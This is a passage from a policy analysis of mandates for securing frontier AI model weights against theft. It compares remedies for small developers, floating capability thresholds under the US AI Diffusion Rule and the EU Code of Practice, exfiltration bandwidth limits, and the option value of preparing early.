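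That exemption could weaken security considerably, because the harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Suppose an established lab and a newcomer have equally capable models, and each faces a 20% chance of theft that a mandate would cut to 5%. Without a mandate, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 36%. Covering both labs cuts it to about 10%, but covering only the established one cuts it to 24%. Exempting the newcomer therefore gives up more than half the benefit, and the loss would be greater if thieves deliberately chose the easier target.

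### Ways to lower the cost for small developers

A government could give newcomers more time, let them share facilities or pay part of their costs instead of exempting them. The table compares these options for a developer that earns $500 million and would otherwise pay $300 million a year. It assumes that ten developers share one facility and that each spends another $10 million on its own staff and offices.

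| Remedy | Developer's yearly cost | Share of revenue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300m | 60% | May keep newcomers out |
| Phase-in over two years | $100m, then $200m, then the full $300m | 20%, 40%, then 60% | Weaker protection at first |
| Shared facility | $40m | 8% | One break-in could expose several developers |
| Government pays half | $150m | 30% | $150m of public money per developer |

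A phase-in is the simplest of these options but suits weight security poorly. Open models are only months behind, so if a newcomer had a year's grace, an open model could match its best model before the company had to protect it. The grace period would make more sense if it started when the company planned its first large training run. The company could then build the protections alongside the model, which is also cheaper than rebuilding a finished data centre.

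Shared facilities do the most to reduce the fixed cost. A cloud company could build one secure site and rent space to several developers. Developers already share some of the design work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which AI labs, chip providers and data-centre operators are writing a common technical plan so that each company needn't invent its own.

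Each tenant would still need vetted staff and, at SL5, shielded rooms for reaching the network, so the cost would not fall to a tenth. The tenants would also depend on a landlord that might sell competing models, as Google does. A public body or a jointly owned company could run the site instead, but the site would still be an attractive target because a single attack might yield several companies' weights.

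Public funding is easiest to defend when it pays for protection that mainly benefits people other than the developer. Subsidising half the bill for ten developers would cost $1.5 billion a year, some of which would go to companies whose investors could easily have paid.

Help in kind may be better value. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers access to government penetration tests and staff-vetting programmes, which even a rich company can't simply buy. The government already offers small defence contractors free counselling and compliance training. Thiergart would reward companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, though cheaper electricity would be worth most to the largest developers.

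Any scheme that certifies facilities or developers needs enough inspectors to avoid delays. Mitch and colleagues describe how delays in the federal programme for approving cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved services. A large developer can wait several months for a certificate, but a start-up may run out of money.

A shared facility with free government testing seems the best option for newcomers, because it cuts their costs without leaving their models exposed. It could also give the open letter's signatories the computing access they want. A government that already planned to pay for start-ups' computing time could provide it in a secure building at an extra cost that would be small compared with that of the chips.

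## How the right policy instrument changes with the gap

Besides setting a strict security standard, a government can ask for disclosure, require reports of theft, let victims sue, pay for protection or negotiate with rivals. Which of these are worthwhile depends largely on how long a stolen model would stay ahead of models with open weights.

### What each gap can justify

The table applies the earlier estimate of a rule's benefit to three gaps, counted from the day a closed model is completed. It uses the same invented inputs, a five-percentage-point cut in the chance of theft and $1 billion of extra harm for each month of lead. A "random" theft is equally likely at any time in the year after completion.

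| Gap | Average lead, random theft | Benefit, random theft | Benefit, theft on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 months | $19m | $150m |
| 7.5 months | 2.3 months | $117m | $375m |
| 15 months | 9 months | $450m | $750m |

A fivefold increase in the gap raises the benefit against a random thief 24-fold. With a three-month gap, a rule costing $300 million a year would not be worth its cost against either thief. It would be worth it only against a thief who strikes early at seven and a half months, and against both at 15 months. A rule costing a few million would be worth it at every gap. The middle row is closest to today's gap, since released open-weight models trail by about five to eight months in general ability.

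The next table compares nine instruments. Its judgements are based on the reasoning in the last column, because no government has tried most of these instruments on model weights.

| Instrument | About 3 months | 6 to 9 months | Over a year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Enough for most models | Useful with audits | Too weak alone | Cheap, but stops few thefts by itself |
| Incident reporting | Yes, within days | Yes, within days | Yes, within days or weeks | Defenders can't use the time left if they don't know about the theft |
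| Minimum standard for all frontier models | SL2 | SL3 | SL4, and SL5 for a few | The cost worth paying rises steeply with the lead |
| Standard tied to tested capability | For the rare model far ahead | Main instrument | Sets the level for each model | A short average gap can hide a long one in a dangerous ability |
| Liability | Weak | Modest | Stronger, up to what the developer can pay | Victims must show that a free model would not have done the same damage |
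| Public funding and intelligence help | Warnings and shared research | Also testing and staff vetting | Also part of the bill for SL4 and SL5 | Much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer |
| Procurement terms | For models holding government secrets | The same | For every frontier supplier | Secrets keep their value after free models catch up |
| Export licences for weights | Little use | For models ahead of open ones | For all frontier weights | Nobody needs to smuggle what they can download |
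| Agreements with rival states | Testing before open release | Testing, and perhaps limits on theft | Limits on theft, if anyone can verify them | The only one of the nine that reaches a rival's releases |

Reporting deadlines should be tightest when the gap is short. A company that takes 15 days to report a theft uses up about 16% of a three-month lead, but only 3% of a 15-month one. A 72-hour deadline would use up about 3% of the three-month lead. The shorter deadline adds little expense because the company has to gather the same facts either way.

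Standards tied to tested capability are useful at a three-month gap because the gap is an average. Open models might be three months behind at programming and 14 months behind at designing a pathogen. A single standard based on the average would leave models that can design pathogens badly protected, and a standard strict enough for those models would burden every company whose model is only good at programming. Testing lets the government require SL4 for models found to be dangerous and much less for the others.

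Liability would adjust to the gap without anyone having to measure it. If a hospital sued a developer after criminals used its stolen model, the developer could answer that they could have done the same damage with a free model. That defence gets weaker as the gap grows, so the developer's expected bill grows too. But a victim would first have to find out which model the criminals used. A company with $10 billion in assets also has little reason to worry about whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $100 billion. Espionage by a foreign state may produce no lawsuit at all. Liability therefore works better as a supplement to a security standard than as a replacement.

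Agreements are probably easiest to reach when two states have similar models, which is also when weight security matters least. Both states then face similar dangers from criminals who download free models, so both could gain from testing models before anyone publishes them. When one state is more than a year ahead, the other would give up its quickest way to catch up by promising not to steal weights, and the leader would struggle to check that it had kept the promise.

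### A threshold that rises with open models

A floating threshold exempts a closed model from the security mandate if it is no better than the best open-weight model. The threshold rises automatically whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so officials don't have to estimate the gap in months.

The United States wrote a floating threshold into export law in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would presume approval for exports to 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refusal for exports anywhere else. Foreign customers could still use the models online, and published weights needed no licence.

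The bureau started its controls at 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. For the same reason, it exempted closed models above that threshold if a more powerful open model existed, arguing that anyone planning an attack would have "no incentive to divert" the closed one.

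The exemption worked through a number that can be called *N*. This is the number of operations someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one. The rule judged capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model needed a licence only if its training had reached:

*threshold* = the larger of 10^26 and *N*

A company could also take a published model and train it further. The result stayed exempt as long as the extra training did not exceed:

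*allowance* = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and *N* / 4

This follows the control list, but the rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The wording of the second figure is also unclear. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) takes it to mean a quarter of the operations used to train the best open model. The article suggested that companies might find it very difficult to compare their own closed models with an open one. They could instead ask the bureau for a ruling.

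Suppose a developer has trained a closed model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and a foreign company then publishes an open model much better than any earlier open model.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, to match the best published model | 0.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Threshold for closed models | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Extra training allowed on a published model | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| The developer's closed model | Needs a licence | Exempt |

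The developer's duty to secure its weights ends overnight because a rival in another country has released an open model. The developer's own model is as dangerous as before, but a thief now gains very little by stealing it, provided the open model is as good at the things a thief cares about.

No company had to apply the test, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. American companies and allied governments had objected to the whole rule, which mostly concerned chips, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a floating threshold can work.

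The rule's legal status then remained unclear for 18 months. In May 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce had to send it to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in force and advised exporters to weigh the risk of ignoring it. The bureau removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

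### The European version

The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar exemption. Its security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A signatory that qualifies for the exemption must still meet the code's other commitments, such as assessing risks.

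The European text compares models' abilities directly, while the American one converted ability into operations. Direct comparison avoids some odd results, but the exemption does not specify which tests determine whether a model is inferior. It also applies only if the closed model is worse than an open one, so a closed model that is exactly as good stays covered.

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was already ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka used. If the European AI Office accepted that index as proof for the exemption, Anthropic's duty to guard Fable 5 would have ended that day at the latest. But the published comparisons of hacking ability predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the duty could have lapsed before anyone knew whether the open model matched Fable 5 at hacking, the ability that mattered most.

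Anthropic would have gained little from the exemption because it also has the stronger Fable 5.2, whose weights it has to protect on presumably much the same systems. A floating threshold mainly helps developers whose best model is no better than a free one. This makes it a better way to spare newcomers than a revenue threshold, which can exempt a company with a model worth stealing.

The EU's other threshold, above which its rules for the most capable models apply, is 10^25 training operations, and officials adjust it manually. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says the code's chairs have publicly suggested 10^26. Raising the threshold by law is slower than letting it adjust automatically, but it gives officials time to check whether the models they are about to exempt are harmless.

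### Why computing power is a poor measure

The diffusion rule assumed six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 42 trillion tokens would just pass 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate this total before training begins and build its security in time, but nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists.

But operations measure what a developer put into a model, and two developers can get very different results from the same number of operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that closed developers had private methods that produced more advanced capabilities from the same computing, but its exemption compared their operations with what published methods would need. If *N* is 4 × 10^26 and a lab's private methods are twice as efficient, a model it trains with 3 × 10^26 operations is as good as one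 that would take 6 × 10^26 with published methods. That model is exempt even though it is better than any open model.

The rule also said that *N* should not fall when published methods improve. If it fell, a company might lose its exemption for an old model that had not changed. But if someone published a method three times as efficient, a new closed model trained that way with 3 × 10^26 operations would match an old-style model trained with 9 × 10^26, yet still be exempt because the threshold would stay at 4 × 10^26. A direct test of ability would keep the old model exempt without exempting the new one.

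The allowance for further training has a similar weakness. A modest amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model at one task. A company could take the best open model and use 9 × 10^25 operations to make it excellent at hacking. The rule would not cover the result, even though nobody could download a comparable model.

The drafters did try to account for distillation, which can produce a strong model with little computing. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to its model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A model trained with 10^24 operations on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train would therefore count as slightly more than 2 × 10^26. The correction is sensible, but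 a regulator would have to rely on the developer's records to apply it.

Open models trail closed ones by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones, so an ability threshold based only on "widely used" benchmarks might lift a duty about four months too early. An aggregate score can also hide weakness in one field behind strength in another.

A better floating threshold would test hacking, biology and AI research separately, on private tasks, and lift the duty only when an open model matched the closed one in all three areas. The duty would also need to stay in place for a short time while independent testers confirmed the result. For a developer that spends $300 million a year on security, a 60-day wait would cost at most about $49 million. The exemption should not cover weights that contain sensitive data, or systems that also hold a stronger unreleased model.

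### Letting the level of security float

The gap could also set how much security a developer needs, instead of switching the duty on and off. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contained a measure that suits this purpose, though it did not present the measure that way. Companies from the listed partner countries could store controlled weights in most other countries without a licence if the building met conditions set out in the rule.

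The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used. Outside assessors would check the building every year against a demanding federal standard, and guards or sensors would watch it around the clock. The operator had to vet staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country such as China. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to copy the whole model within six months had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface.

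The present gap between closed and open models is close to six months. A thief who needed longer than that to copy a model's weights would probably finish after an equally good model was openly available. Copying a one-terabyte file takes six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. With a three-month gap, a limit of about 127 kilobytes a second would be enough, and with a 12-month gap the limit would have to be about 32. A regulator could revise the limit each year as the gap changed. The calculation assumes that the thief has one connection, since ten connections used together would copy the file ten times as fast.

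An export rule applies only when something leaves the country, so none of these conditions would have protected weights that stayed inside the United States. The conditions also expressly did not apply to intentional publication, so a company refused permission to store its weights in a guarded building in Brazil could still have posted them online.

### When rivals stop publishing

All of this assumes that foreign developers will keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, the gap between closed and open models would widen even if nobody's research slowed down.

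Z.ai has shown some caution. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and later helped the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI write guidance on when to release weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

They conclude that warning signs should stop an open release earlier than they would stop a closed one. In an invented example, a developer that scores models for dangerous ability from 0 to 100 might sell online access to a model that scores 70, because it can monitor customers and close accounts, but refuse to publish the weights of any model above 50. The framework applies only to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, and it treats open release as valuable in general. If Chinese developers followed it, they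 would probably keep publishing most models and withhold the few that are best at hacking or biology. The gap would then widen first in the abilities that matter most for weight security, while the gap on general benchmarks might hardly change.

So far this is guidance rather than a change of course, and Moonshot published the weights of its strongest model as recently as November. Financial pressure, like safety concerns, could lead developers to withhold weights, since a company that needs revenue may prefer to sell access to its best model. Lambert predicts funding trouble at Chinese labs, which would make that more likely.

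A Chinese move towards closed models would help criminals who steal American weights more than it would help the Chinese government. Suppose a Chinese lab matches an American model after seven months. If the lab publishes its model, a criminal and the Chinese government each lose any advantage from having stolen the American one. If the lab keeps its model closed and the next open developer needs 12 months, the criminal's lead grows from seven months to 12. The Chinese government's lead stays at seven if it can use the Chinese lab's model. Rivals that stop publishing therefore strengthen the case for SL3, which is meant to stop criminals, much more than the case for SL5.

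The recent record suggests the change could be small. On Raschka's index, the best American open model caught up with Claude Fable 5 about a month after Moonshot's did, so Chinese releases shortened the gap at that level by only about a month. The true effect might be larger, because American open developers would have fewer Chinese models to learn from.

Thieves could also target a closed Chinese model. If it were as good as the American one and less well guarded, a criminal group would steal the Chinese model instead, and American security rules would no longer protect anyone from that group. This is the best argument for discussing weight security with a rival government. China presumably doesn't want criminals to have its best model either, and the two governments could exchange general methods of defence without revealing where their weights are.

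### The American debate about open weights

The US government could also try to restrict Chinese open models. Astral Codex Ten reports that parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights because China makes the best open models, but have not asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral in public. Amodei and the signatories of the industry letter have argued against restrictions.

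A ban on Chinese open models would barely widen the gap for a thief, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would still download the models from foreign sites. Regulators who set a floating threshold should therefore keep counting a banned model for as long as people can get it. If they stopped counting it, American companies would have to spend more on guarding closed weights that were no more worth stealing than before.

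Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. He expects the government to ban them after the first serious attack, so he thinks campaigners who demand a ban earlier would use up their political influence and still lose. He accepts that waiting means tolerating some expensive hacks, and possibly some deaths, before anyone acts.

If he is right, the law could change within weeks of an attack. An American ban on publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers, so it might not change the gap much. But if Beijing also responded to the attack by keeping China's best models closed, there would be no new open models to close the gap with the American ones. Closed weights would quickly become much more valuable to steal, and companies would have to protect them with the security they already had.

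### Preparing before the gap widens

Strong security can't be built in weeks. The diffusion rule gave operators a year to meet its conditions, which relied mostly on established standards. SL5 may not be possible until 2028 or 2029. A government that waits for a wide gap before asking for strong protection may get that protection after the most dangerous models have been stolen.

Building everything now could also be a mistake, because the gap may stay small. The government can instead pay for the slow parts now and decide about the rest later. Economists call the value of being able to wait "option value". In the following example, the gap either widens to more than a year or stays small, and nobody will know which for two years.

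- **Build now.** Full protection costs $1.2 billion. It prevents $5 billion of harm if the gap widens and $0.3 billion if it doesn't.
- **Wait.** If the gap widens, the government starts then and spends the same $1.2 billion, but protection arrives so late that it prevents only $2 billion of harm.
- **Prepare.** The government spends $0.2 billion now on designs, chip features and trained inspectors. If the gap widens, it spends another $1 billion, finishes within months and prevents $4 billion of harm. If the gap stays short, it stops there.

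| Choice | Net result if the gap widens | Net result if it stays short | Average at a 30% chance of widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $3.8bn | −$0.9bn | $0.51bn |
| Wait | $0.8bn | $0 | $0.24bn |
| Prepare | $2.8bn | −$0.2bn | $0.70bn |

If *p* is the chance that the gap widens, the expected value in billions of dollars is 0.8*p* for waiting, 3*p* − 0.2 for preparing, and 4.7*p* − 0.9 for building now. Preparing is therefore the best choice on average when *p* is between about 9% and 41%, with waiting better below that range and building now better above it. Preparing costs little if the gap stays short and prevents most of the harm if it widens, although in hindsight one of the other two options would always have been better.

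The exact percentages depend on invented costs, but preparing is the best choice over a wide range, so even someone who thinks open models will probably keep up can support it. Opponents would have to argue that the early work is expensive, that it would save little time later, or that the gap is almost certain not to widen.

Early work should be whatever takes longest and costs least. Developers can request the chip features they will need and leave room for shielded areas in new data centres. A government can train inspectors, set up staff vetting and agree on private tests of dangerous abilities before it needs them. Most of this would still be useful for military or other secret models even if open models caught up completely.

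A law also needs to state in advance what would lead the government to impose the full requirement. It might require SL4 once independent tests show that a closed model is more than nine months ahead of open ones in a dangerous ability. A written trigger would give developers time to plan, and officials wouldn't have to win a political argument just when they need to act. Testers can't observe a nine-month gap until nine months have passed, so the trigger would have to rely partly on forecasts, based for instance on how far open models trail the closed one and how fast they have been improving.

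If a developer needed six months to complete its defences after a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's, the lead of nearly five months would end before the defences were ready. At least one small, heavily protected site would therefore have to exist beforehand so that a developer could move an unexpectedly dangerous model there within days. The site would not need to serve customers, and several developers could share its cost.
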